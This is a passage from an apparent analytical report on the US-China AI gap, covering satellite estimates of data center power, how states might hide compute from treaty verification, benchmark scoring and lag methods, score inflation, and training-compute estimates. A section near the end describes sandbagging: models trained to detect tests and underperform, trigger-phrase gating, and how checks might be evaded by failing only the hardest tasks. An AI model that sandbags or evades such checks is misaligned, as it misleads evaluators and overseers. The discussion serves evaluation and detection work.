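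The estimate for Colossus 2 is much better supported, because SpaceX described the site in the filing for its stock market listing. The filing lists at least 440,000 processors with about 830 MW of server power. Adding 14% for other computing equipment gives the estimate of 946 MW. The cooling visible in images could support about 850 MW and the gas turbines about 900 MW, so three kinds of evidence roughly agree, while Horinger has no comparable evidence.

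The table shows how much Horinger's estimated computing capacity depends on the chip type if its power stays at 170 MW. It uses Epoch AI's estimates of power per H100e at three sites, including one described in *Alibaba Zhangbei*.

| Chips assumed | Site used for the ratio | Kilowatts per H100e | Compute in 170 MW, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | Alibaba Zhangbei | 5.3 | 32,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C and 910B | Huawei Horinger | 2.1 | 81,000 |
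| Nvidia B200 and B300 | Colossus 2 | 0.85 | 200,000 |

The same image could therefore mean 32,000 or 200,000 H100e. The guess about which chips are installed is fairly safe at Horinger, since Huawei has every reason to use its own chips there, but less safe at a larger site in the same region. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates 221 MW and 123,000 H100e on the assumption that the site uses 910Cs, but it describes ByteDance's ownership of the chips as speculative. If ByteDance does own the chips and they are smuggled or specially licensed Blackwells, the same buildings could hold about 260,000 H100e.

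Power may become an even worse guide to compute at Horinger. Epoch expects another building to open there in early 2028 with Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, which would raise the campus's power by 63% but its compute by only 36%.

Despite these uncertainties, Colossus 2 clearly has more compute than Horinger. Even the top of Horinger's 90% range, 141,000 H100e, would be only 13% of Colossus 2's compute, and Horinger would reach 18% if it were full of Nvidia's best chips. The gap has probably widened since, because by the end of November Epoch AI had raised its figures for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100e. By those figures, Horinger has 14% of Colossus 2's power and 5% to 6% of its compute.

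### Error ranges and missing sites

Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be as little as half or as much as twice what Epoch's formula predicts. The errors were smaller where Epoch had another estimate to compare with, and its results were between 77% and 118% of that estimate. But Epoch had adjusted the formula using the same data, so this is not a fully independent test. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* says that about 80% of its power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Horinger, that range is roughly 120 to 240 MW.

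Other analysts can check the arithmetic more easily than the image analysis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail how to analyze an image. SemiAnalysis has a similar model but sells it to clients.

Missing sites are a bigger problem than measurement errors when estimating a national total. Epoch estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Its coverage of China is much lower. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart of Epoch's data from when the database had 86 sites, counts three in China and attributes the low number to what open sources can verify. By November, Epoch had published estimates for at least four Chinese sites. The three discussed here total 236,000 H100e, about 13% of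 the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates for China, excluding rented chips.

Commercial analysts have found many more buildings. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis tracks more than 1,000 data centers in China with over 24 gigawatts of capacity, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States. It also notes that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15. The SemiAnalysis totals include ordinary data centers, so they can't be converted into AI compute. The United States leads by only 2.3 to 1 in total capacity, but by about 7 to 1 in AI compute.

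The Federal Reserve note *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* used an older Epoch dataset of AI clusters that covered an estimated 10 to 20% of global capacity. It treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because the dataset includes only verified systems and China discloses little about its infrastructure. China's recorded total rose more than sixfold in 2024, to 349 exaflops, but reached only 359 by July 2025. Huawei was making hundreds of thousands of chips a year at the time, so it is more likely that analysts lost track of new clusters than that China stopped building them. The industry ministry's figure for mid-2025 is 788 exaflops, more than twice the dataset's total.

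China's *share* of the world total in this dataset, about 18%, is not necessarily a lower bound. The dataset misses most American computing power too, and if it misses a larger fraction of the American total than of the Chinese one, the share is too high.

### Could a country hide a large data center?

A site like Stargate Abilene is hard to miss. It takes a few thousand construction workers around two years to build and occupies a plot larger than 450 soccer fields, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that large sites can be found from their cooling equipment alone.

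Epoch learns of most sites from announcements and news reports, and it misses about half of the world's AI compute even though few owners are trying to hide it. An unannounced Chinese site could appear in satellite images for years without a public analyst looking at the right one. An intelligence agency that regularly photographs the whole country should find more, particularly if it starts its search from power lines and substations.

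Fast construction makes the search harder. Everlyn and colleagues say that Chinese builders routinely deliver 100 MW facilities in under 12 months, although the buildings at Horinger took closer to two years.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests using infrared images to find undeclared data centers, because a working data center may stay at nearly the same temperature day and night. According to the paper, ordinary images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. The North zone at Horinger is a partial counterexample, since the density of cooling equipment did distinguish the two there. Amazon's standard buildings support the paper's doubts about ordinary images, because they have no obvious fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of the company's AI chips. A rival could hide a cluster by copying an ordinary-looking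 design, though Epoch expects this to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space.

A data center built underground would be hidden from view but would still have to release its heat. Removing 170 MW with water that warms by 5°C would take about 8 cubic meters of water per second, the flow of a small river. Digging also leaves traces, and intelligence agencies already use geophysical sensors to detect underground construction. An underwater data center would have plenty of cooling. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether thermal, acoustic and visual surveillance could find such sites, but notes that it is unclear whether anyone could build them at the scale needed to train frontier models.

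A rival can also avoid the electricity grid by generating its own power, but satellites can still detect the generators. SpaceX put gas turbines for Colossus 2 across the state border in Mississippi, and Epoch found them in images and used them to check its estimate. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) is therefore too pessimistic about satellites when it calls concealment relatively straightforward at any scale. It is right about power records, since an owner can stay off the grid and monitoring the grid requires the utility's cooperation.

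*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centers need many specialized components besides chips, so suppliers' statements and records could also expose a hidden site, as could workers' posts on social media. The paper also proposes inspections for hidden rooms and undeclared clusters, but the country concerned would have to consent. Without an agreement, a foreign analyst has to rely on images, leaks and trade records.

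In principle, an analyst could also look for a secret data center by subtracting the chips in known data centers from the country's total. A site matching Colossus 2 would need about 1.5 million chips of the type used at Horinger, roughly as many as Huawei is expected to make of all types in 2026. Even that many missing chips would not stand out at present, because public analysts have not located most of China's chips. The three sites above leave about 1.6 million of ChinaTalk's 1.8 million H100e unlocated. Nearly all of that capacity is probably in ordinary commercial and government data centers, but public data could not rule out a large secret site among them.

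### Many small sites

Small data centers are much easier to hide. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, a site with 1,000 H100e of efficient chips draws about 1 MW, which is similar to a large hospital, a hotel or a refrigerated warehouse, so its power use doesn't distinguish it. Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers worldwide are around that size, so even a complete list would contain far too many to inspect.

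Dispersing compute takes more sites when the chips are less efficient. Spreading the compute of Colossus 2 over 1 MW sites would take about 950 sites with Nvidia's chips and 2,300 with Huawei's. A more practical plan with Huawei's chips might use 47 sites of 50 MW each. Epoch says it has trouble finding data centers below 100 MW, and a country that already has more than 1,000 data centers could build dozens of that size without attracting much attention.

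Such a network could serve users and do much of the post-training, but pre-training is harder because it needs faster connections between sites. Suppose the sites train a model with a trillion parameters and exchange two bytes per parameter after every step. That is 2 terabytes, which takes 40 seconds over one link of 400 gigabits per second, or 0.4 seconds over a hundred such links. A government that controls the national telecom operators could probably build that many between a few large sites. Connecting 2,300 small sites that well would be a huge project with its own suppliers and construction crews.

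China has tested long-distance networks. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, an article by the data center services company Introl, repeats a claim that a network across 40 cities achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data center. That number means little unless we know the model's size and how often the sites exchanged data. The claim and the telecom operators' demonstrations together make training across several sites credible, but they are not evidence that anyone has trained a frontier model this way.

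### Buildings with few chips

The opposite error is to credit a country with chips that were never installed. China can build data centers faster than it can fill them, as Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* points out about a new site of the Chinese developer Z.ai. At Horinger's 1.5 kilowatts per chip, using the full gigawatt would take about 670,000 Ascend 910Cs. Huawei shipped around 812,000 AI chips of all types in 2025, so Z.ai alone would have needed the equivalent of four-fifths of a year's output. One gigawatt is much more likely to be the load the site can eventually support than the power its chips were drawing when it opened.

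Most half-empty data centers in China are that way for commercial reasons. Everlyn and colleagues explain that the industry grew by serving many small customers, which left it with high vacancy in some places and a shortage of space suitable for AI in others. An empty building from that period usually lacks the cooling for AI chips, so an analyst should be able to tell from its roof that it is not an AI data center. A modern building still waiting for chips is harder to judge because its roof looks the same as that of a full one.

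A government that wanted to look stronger could deliberately put up data center buildings and leave them empty. Epoch estimates that a data center with a gigawatt of IT power costs about $38 billion, of which $12 billion is for construction and the rest for servers and networks. A convincing shell would therefore cost about a third as much as a working data center. That is expensive for a bluff, but a developer who expects to get chips later would lose little by building early.

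Signs of operation give only partial evidence of what a data center contains. Moving fans show that the cooling is on, but it could also be on in a nearly empty building. Snow is more informative. In December 2025, it lay in the fan openings of some chillers at Alibaba's Zhangbei site. Warm air from a working unit would have melted it, so Epoch concluded that those chillers were idle. Heat is the hardest sign to fake, because the owner would have to use roughly as much electricity as the missing chips would. Repeated infrared images could therefore expose an empty building, but they could not distinguish a building full of 910Cs from one running Blackwells on the same amount of power.

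## Benchmark scores and the number of months behind

Chips and data centers limit what a country can build. To find out what its models can do, analysts test them on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. They combine the results into one score, then work out when the leading country's models reached the same level.

### From many tests to one score

Averaging the percentages is simple but misleading. If good models solve nearly all the tasks on most of the benchmarks, two of them will have similar averages even if one is far better at hard tasks. An analyst also can't use averages to compare models that were tested on different benchmarks.

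*Item response theory*, a method that psychologists developed for scoring exams, deals with both problems by estimating the ability of each test taker and the difficulty of each question together. CAISI uses one of its simplest versions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model has a 50% probability of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and the probability rises toward 100% as ability exceeds difficulty. For its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks to find the abilities and difficulties that best explained which tasks each model had solved.

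The difference between two ability scores is easier to interpret than either score alone. Under this formula, the odds of success are e^(θ − δ), so the task's difficulty cancels out when an analyst divides one model's odds by another's. CAISI scales the scores so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, a 460-point gap that implies GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high on every task. If V4 Pro solves a task 50% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time. If V4 Pro solves it 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 61% of the time.

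The result still depends on a judgment about how to weight each field. CAISI gives equal weight to five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks but solved only 32% of the cyber tasks, against 46% for Opus. Giving mathematics more weight would have reduced Opus's 199-point lead.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the ability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise around that level. A benchmark with a steep slope separates models of similar ability well. Models don't all have to take the same tests, because the index compares each score with what a model of a given ability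 should get on that benchmark. The scale is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Both methods use one number to describe a model's ability in every field. That works reasonably well for models that are good at the same things, but less well for a country whose models are close to the frontier in coding and far from it in cyber.

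### Scores based on votes

The website Arena ranks models by votes. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two models without knowing which is which, and picks the better one. Arena's scores are similar to chess ratings. The formula resembles CAISI's, except that each model competes against another model instead of a task:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's score − B's score) / 400))

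Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* used these scores to compare the two countries. In March 2026 the top US model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The report called this a 2.7% lead and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed".

With a 39-point gap, voters should prefer the American model in about 56% of comparisons, a small but real advantage. The 2.7% figure is meaningless because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every score would reduce the percentage gap to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would raise it to 8.4%, without changing any predicted votes.

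The 39-point gap is easier to understand as the time the leader took to gain that many points. According to the AI Index, the top US score was 1,405 in February 2025, so it rose by 98 points over the next 13 months, or about 7.5 a month. At that rate, 39 points is about five months of progress. Less than two months after the AI Index comparison, CAISI placed V4 Pro eight months behind, about level with GPT-5. "2.7% behind" and "eight months behind" therefore differ mostly in their units. The remaining difference, between five and eight months, arises because the two comparisons used different Chinese models and different tests.

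Votes also measure which answer people prefer, rather than whether a model solved the task. Many everyday requests are easy enough for both models to answer well, so voters choose by style. They also can't easily check whether a long program works. Axios reported in July 2026 that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's test of front-end coding, where people can judge the result by looking at a web page. These votes are good evidence of which models customers will like, but weak evidence of how well the models can do research or carry out cyberattacks.

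### Three ways to measure the lag

The number of months behind on a given day is

today's date − the date on which the leader reached the follower's current best score

The US probably never had a model with exactly the Chinese model's score, because the best US score jumps each time a company releases a better model. An analyst can measure the lag from the release date of the US model that scored just above the Chinese one, which tends to give a short lag, or the one that scored just below, which gives a longer lag. The analyst can also draw a straight line through the scores of the US frontier models and use the date when the line crosses the Chinese score.

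The table shows the lag of Chinese models on the day of their release under all three methods, calculated from Epoch AI's September 2026 scores and trend line.

| Chinese model | Release date | ECI | Months behind, next US model above | Months behind, next US model below | Months behind, US trend line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 20, 2025 | 139.7 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 6, 2025 | 146.1 | 6.7 | 7.2 | 6.3 |
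| Kimi K2.6 | April 20, 2026 | 151.0 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 24, 2026 | 149.2 | 8.5 | 10.4 | 9.2 |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4 | 5.3 | 5.1 |

The method matters most when the leader has just made a big jump. DeepSeek released R1 a month after OpenAI's o1, which scored three points higher, and four months after o1-mini, which scored three points lower. R1 was either one month or four months behind, depending on which model it is compared with. scaling01 prefers trend lines because they don't depend on the dates of individual releases. But a straight line can hide a real change of pace, and its estimate doesn't always fall between the other two.

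Uncertainty about the scores can affect the estimated lag even more than the method does. Epoch's 90% range for K3 is 154.7 to 159.7. If K3's true score is at the low end, the next US model above it is GPT-5.2 Pro, and K3 was 7.1 months behind. If its score is at the high end, the next US model is GPT-5.5 Pro, and K3 was 2.8 months behind.

A lag also grows by a day every day until the follower releases a higher-scoring model. When Epoch collected its data on September 1, K3 still had the highest Chinese score, and its lag had grown from 4.4 months to 5.9. Estimates published in the week of a major Chinese release will therefore usually show a smaller lag than China's average.

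To avoid this, Epoch AI calculated the lag for every day from 2023 to about the end of 2025, treating scores within one point as equal. Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The maximum was in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, 14 months after OpenAI released it. These extremes suggest that Epoch measured from the US model scoring just below each Chinese model, since measuring from the one just above would put R1 only one month behind.

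All of these are backward-looking lags. A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will take to reach the leader's *current* level. scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, launched in April 2026, would score about 161 on the ECI, and projected that Chinese models would reach that score in March 2027. That is a lag of 11 months, with a range of about 9 to 14, compared with a backward-looking lag of 6 months between the same trend lines. The forward-looking lag is more useful for judging how long an advantage will last, but it is a forecast that assumes Chinese progress continues at the same pace.

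### The same gap as four months or seven

In May 2026 Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. This is nearly a comparison of China with the United States, because almost all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. The average gap since January was 8 points, which Epoch reported as four months. But at 14 points a year, 8 points takes almost seven months:

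8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months

Epoch noted that the gap was similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

The four-month figure is lower because of the rule Epoch used to decide when an open model had caught up. Epoch recalculated all the scores many times, each time with a random sample of the benchmark results. If an open model scored higher than an older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch counted it as caught up, so a model that was probably worse could pass. When Epoch instead required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grew to six months.

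Under this rule, an open model can count as level with a more recent closed one when fewer test results make the scores less certain. An analyst who tested a rival's models less thoroughly would therefore report them as closer to the frontier. Six or seven months is a better estimate of the lag than four months, which is closer to the shortest lag that the data don't rule out.

### What government tests found

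CAISI has tested a series of Chinese models since NIST published its first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025. In November of that year, it tested Kimi K2 Thinking on eight benchmarks and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time. The model scored 93% on one mathematics competition, compared with 92% for GPT-5, and was almost level with GPT-5 on a broad test of knowledge. It was clearly behind on tasks that required many steps with software tools. It fixed 56% of the bugs in a software engineering benchmark, compared with 63% for GPT-5, and solved 40% of the challenges in the cyber benchmark Cybench, compared with 74%.

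CAISI's summary understated its own test results for K2 Thinking. CAISI called the model only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. The two models tied on Cybench, but on CVE-Bench, the other cyber benchmark, K2 Thinking scored 51% and V3.1 scored 37%.

The following July, CAISI (2026) concluded that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released but still behind the US frontier.

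The joint British and American tests of Kimi K3 later that month covered only cyber capabilities. One of them, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets toward a working attack. UK AISI and CAISI report that K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The last milestone is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3 reached it in none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it in 20 on average.

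The other test was the simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two best models. On average, it got six steps further than GLM-5.2. The simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so completing the attack doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended company. The two institutes did not convert any of these results into months.

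### Estimates from the autumn of 2026

The most optimistic recent figures for China come from Bloomberg Intelligence, whose measure of the performance gap with the US fell from 9% in May to 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that the gap was about 3% by October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

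Percentages like these are hard to interpret even when the scale has a real zero. Suppose one model solves 97% of a set of tasks and another solves 94%. The gap is about 3%, but the second model fails twice as often. As models approach the top of a benchmark, the percentage gap between them shrinks whether or not the follower is catching up.

China Daily also quotes Zhang Yaqin, founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, who puts the gap at two to three months. Zhang thinks the gap was two to three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough, far more than the maximum of 14 months in Epoch's data. But two to three months is a defensible figure for the best Chinese models on some measures. Artificial Analysis, a model-testing company, publishes an index that is 58% agent tasks and short coding problems. On that index, scaling01 found Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind when it came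 out, and 2.9 months behind by trend lines. The equivalent figures on the ECI were 4.4 to 5.3 months and 6.1 months.

At the other extreme, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that the lag could grow to nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. This is a prediction, so it doesn't contradict a smaller lag in October.

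The best-documented estimates of the lag are still those based on the ECI, which range from four to six months for K3 in the summer of 2026, depending on the method and date. The frontier should have gained another 3.5 points between early September and early December if it followed Epoch's trend. Without a new Chinese model to match that gain, the lag would have grown by three months.

### How scores get inflated

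Developers have several ways to raise a benchmark score without making a model more useful. The crudest is *contamination*, in which test questions end up in the training data and the model partly memorizes the answers. This can happen by accident, because people post and discuss popular benchmarks on websites that developers use as training data.

A developer can make a model look stronger without cheating by choosing which benchmark results to publish. Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks, and by scaling01's count K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Twelve of the 35 tested vision, but none tested cyber skills or the ability to work with very long documents, and none was a serious test of mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older.

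Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark, for example by training it on very similar tasks, so that it improves much more on the benchmark than elsewhere. Stanford HAI describes a study by Singh and colleagues of Arena, which ranks models by votes. The study found that if a company can try several versions of a model in private and publish only the best one, its score will be too high, partly through luck. It also found that training on data from Arena improved performance on tests derived from it. American companies face the same suspicion. Critics accused Meta of using special variants of its Llama 4 model to climb the rankings, and of possibly training it on test data, which Meta disputed.

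A private test set prevents most of this, because a developer can't train on questions it has never seen. V4 Pro's results show how a model may perform on unfamiliar tests. All figures are percentages of tasks solved in CAISI's evaluation.

| Benchmark | Who can see the tasks | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 92 | 97 | +5 |
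| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 91 | 90 | −1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 79 | 74 | −5 |
| PortBench (software) | Only CAISI | 60 | 44 | −16 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | A few outside parties | 63 | 46 | −17 |

V4 was within five points of Opus 4.6 on the public tests and 16 or 17 points behind on the others. The software benchmarks are the most useful comparison because they cover the same field. The larger gap on non-public tests would be expected if DeepSeek had tuned V4 to public ones, and Epoch AI has found that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than closed models do.

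V4's weaker result on PortBench than on SWE-Bench isn't proof of tuning or contamination. SWE-Bench tests bug fixing, while PortBench tests translating a program into another programming language, and V4 may be worse at translation. A cleaner test would use new questions of the same type and difficulty as the public ones. If a model's score fell sharply on them, tuning or contamination would be the most likely explanation.

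Private tests can also leak. A closed model normally runs on its developer's servers, so the developer could record the questions during the first test and train the next model on them. CAISI avoided this with V4 by running the published weights on chips rented from cloud providers. An evaluator can't do the same with a closed model, so over several rounds of testing, such leaks would be more likely to benefit American developers than Chinese ones.

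### Objections to CAISI's method

The main drawback of private tests is that outsiders can't check them. Nobody outside CAISI can tell whether PortBench has faulty tasks or favors American models. CAISI replies that it chose its benchmarks in advance, but that doesn't answer this objection.

The ECI, which Epoch AI builds from a different collection of benchmarks and with a different formula, offers better support for CAISI's result. It puts V4 Pro at 149.2, just below GPT-5's 150, and GPT-5 is also the model that CAISI found most similar to V4 Pro.

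The eight-month estimate is weaker evidence about China as a whole than about V4, which is one company's model. CAISI said that V4 was the best Chinese model it had evaluated, but Kimi K2.6 had come out four days earlier and has a higher ECI score, which would put K2.6 two to four months closer to the frontier. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, so K2.6 may not have been better.

V4 can look cheap or expensive depending on which model an evaluator compares it with. CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token than V4, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 was cheaper on most benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% above.

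CAISI left out the more expensive American models and compared V4 with the toughest competitor on price, GPT-5.4 mini, which made V4's advantage look smaller than it would have against a typical American flagship. The rule seems reasonable for comparing models a buyer might choose between, since the two had similar ability scores, 749 for GPT-5.4 mini and 800 for V4. It would be a poor guide to how efficiently each country builds AI, because CAISI used the developers' list prices and a company can sell below cost.

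CAISI also counted only tasks that both models solved, which excludes the cost of failed attempts. It left out PortBench because CAISI's method can't yet handle that benchmark's type of scoring, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini.

### Could a model score low on purpose?

A developer that wanted to hide a model's ability could train it to fail certain tasks unless the prompt contained a secret phrase. It could also train the model to tell tests from ordinary use and give worse answers in tests, a practice known as *sandbagging*.

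Some Chinese models can now tell, at least some of the time, that they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports research showing that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months. In one test, DeepSeek's V4 Pro noted in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. That was a test of behavior, however, and noticing a test does not mean deliberately failing it. Neither CAISI's findings on K2 Thinking and V4 nor the joint report on K3 mentions any sign of deliberate failure.

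Chinese developers also have a commercial reason not to sandbag, since they compete for customers and investors and a low score costs them money. V4's results suggest an effort to score well more than they suggest sandbagging, because it did best on the well-known public benchmarks that a model could most easily recognize as tests.

Evaluators can look for hidden ability in an open-weight model by training it briefly on correct answers, which may bring back a skill the developer suppressed much faster than it could teach a new one. They can also check the results for unusual patterns. Under item response models, an AI model that solves hard tasks should also solve most easy ones, so one that passes hard tasks but fails easy ones deserves a closer look. A careful developer could evade this second check by making the model fail only the hardest tasks, so that it looks like an ordinary weaker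 model.

Accidentally low scores are a more common problem. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in the instructions, the software tools and the number of tokens each model may use. This matters little to a comparison if every model is affected equally. But a fixed token limit puts models that need more tokens at a disadvantage, and Moonshot's hosting arrangements for K3 limited which cyber tests UK AISI and CAISI could run. A high score on a private test is therefore stronger evidence than a low one, because a weak model has almost no way to score high, but a strong model can score low because of a poor setup, a tight token limit or a developer that wants it to fail.

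## What a released model reveals and what it hides

Benchmark scores show what a model can do, but not how its developer built it. When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can also learn its size and design and estimate how much computing power its training took.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in two steps, so readers can see what the weights added. On July 16, 2026, Moonshot opened K3 to users as an online service and promised the weights by July 27 (Kimi, 2026). K3 is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which contains many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token (16 of 896 in K3). The parameters it uses for a token are its *active* parameters. Before the weights came out, *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* estimated that K3 had 50 billion active parameters. The model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion, out of 2.8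 trillion parameters in total.

Anyone with the weights can confirm these figures and work out what hardware K3 needs. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights fill about 1.4 terabytes, so running one copy takes at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, the amount on an H800. Outsiders can also check whether a developer's prices cover its costs. In January 2025 DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output from its R1 model, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) points out that R1's price depended on the cost of renting chips, not on a single seller, because its weights were public.

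### Estimating training compute

The standard estimate needs only two numbers:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

*ScAn-Bench* (2026) explains the 6 as the sum of about 2 operations per parameter per token when the model makes a prediction and about 4 more when the training software calculates how to correct the error.

K3's weights supply the number of active parameters but not the number of tokens, which Moonshot has not disclosed. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assumed 35 trillion, the figure Meituan gave for LongCat 2.0:

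6 × 104 × 10⁹ × 35 × 10¹² ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Their published estimate is 2.4 × 10²⁵. The extra 10% may account for work the formula leaves out, such as comparing tokens with one another in long texts, but the unknown token count affects the estimate much more.

| Assumed training tokens | Reason for the assumption | K3's training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion | Same as Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
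| 35 trillion | Same as LongCat 2.0 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 70 trillion | Twice as many as LongCat 2.0 | 4.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 160 trillion | Number needed to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |

*Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) gives the K2 figure, so Moonshot disclosed less about K3's training than about K2's. The last row matters because a 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. To reach that level, K3 would have needed more than four times the 36 trillion tokens that *Limite 1B* (2026) gives for Alibaba's Qwen3. An analyst can therefore be fairly confident that K3's pre-training stayed below the reporting level, even without knowing the true figure.

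Training compute is a poor guide to ability when the models come from different developers. Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute for many models and labels each estimate with its level of confidence.

| Model | Release | Weights public? | Training compute, FLOP | Epoch's label | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | Yes | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 142.2 |
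| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | No | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 144.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Yes | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 146.5 |

By these estimates, Grok 4 took about 120 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.2 and scored one point higher. Methods also improve from one generation to the next. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot reports that K3 used compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. The formula gives 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for K2 and about 7 times as much for K3, assuming K3 was trained on 35 trillion tokens. Matching K3 with K2's methods would have taken about 18 times K2's compute.

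For closed models, analysts sometimes work backward from benchmark scores to estimate compute. In January 2025 Epoch AI did this for 11 important models whose compute figures it lacked, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Such estimates may be good enough for drawing a long-term trend, but an analyst can't use them to judge how efficiently American developers turn compute into ability, because the method already assumes a level of efficiency.

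### What the weights leave out

Moonshot published its method for collecting training data but not the data, as Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes. Outsiders therefore can't count the tokens or check the data for benchmark questions or text written by other companies' models.

The weights also contain no record of experiments or failed runs. If the final run is a fifth or less of total development compute, as Tech Buzz China and Cunningham suggest, K3's development took at least 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) spent much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Adding up the final training runs of a country's released models would therefore miss most of the compute its developers used.

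Post-training can change a model's ability without changing its size. In July 2026 DeepSeek released new weights for V4 Flash with the same design and number of parameters as the April version. DeepSeek says that further post-training made it substantially better than the preview of the larger V4 Pro on several agent and coding benchmarks. The formula gives the same pre-training compute for both versions of V4 Flash. Moonshot disclosed that it created 51.2 million small virtual computers to train and test K3, but that number is hard to convert into FLOP without knowing how long each one ran.

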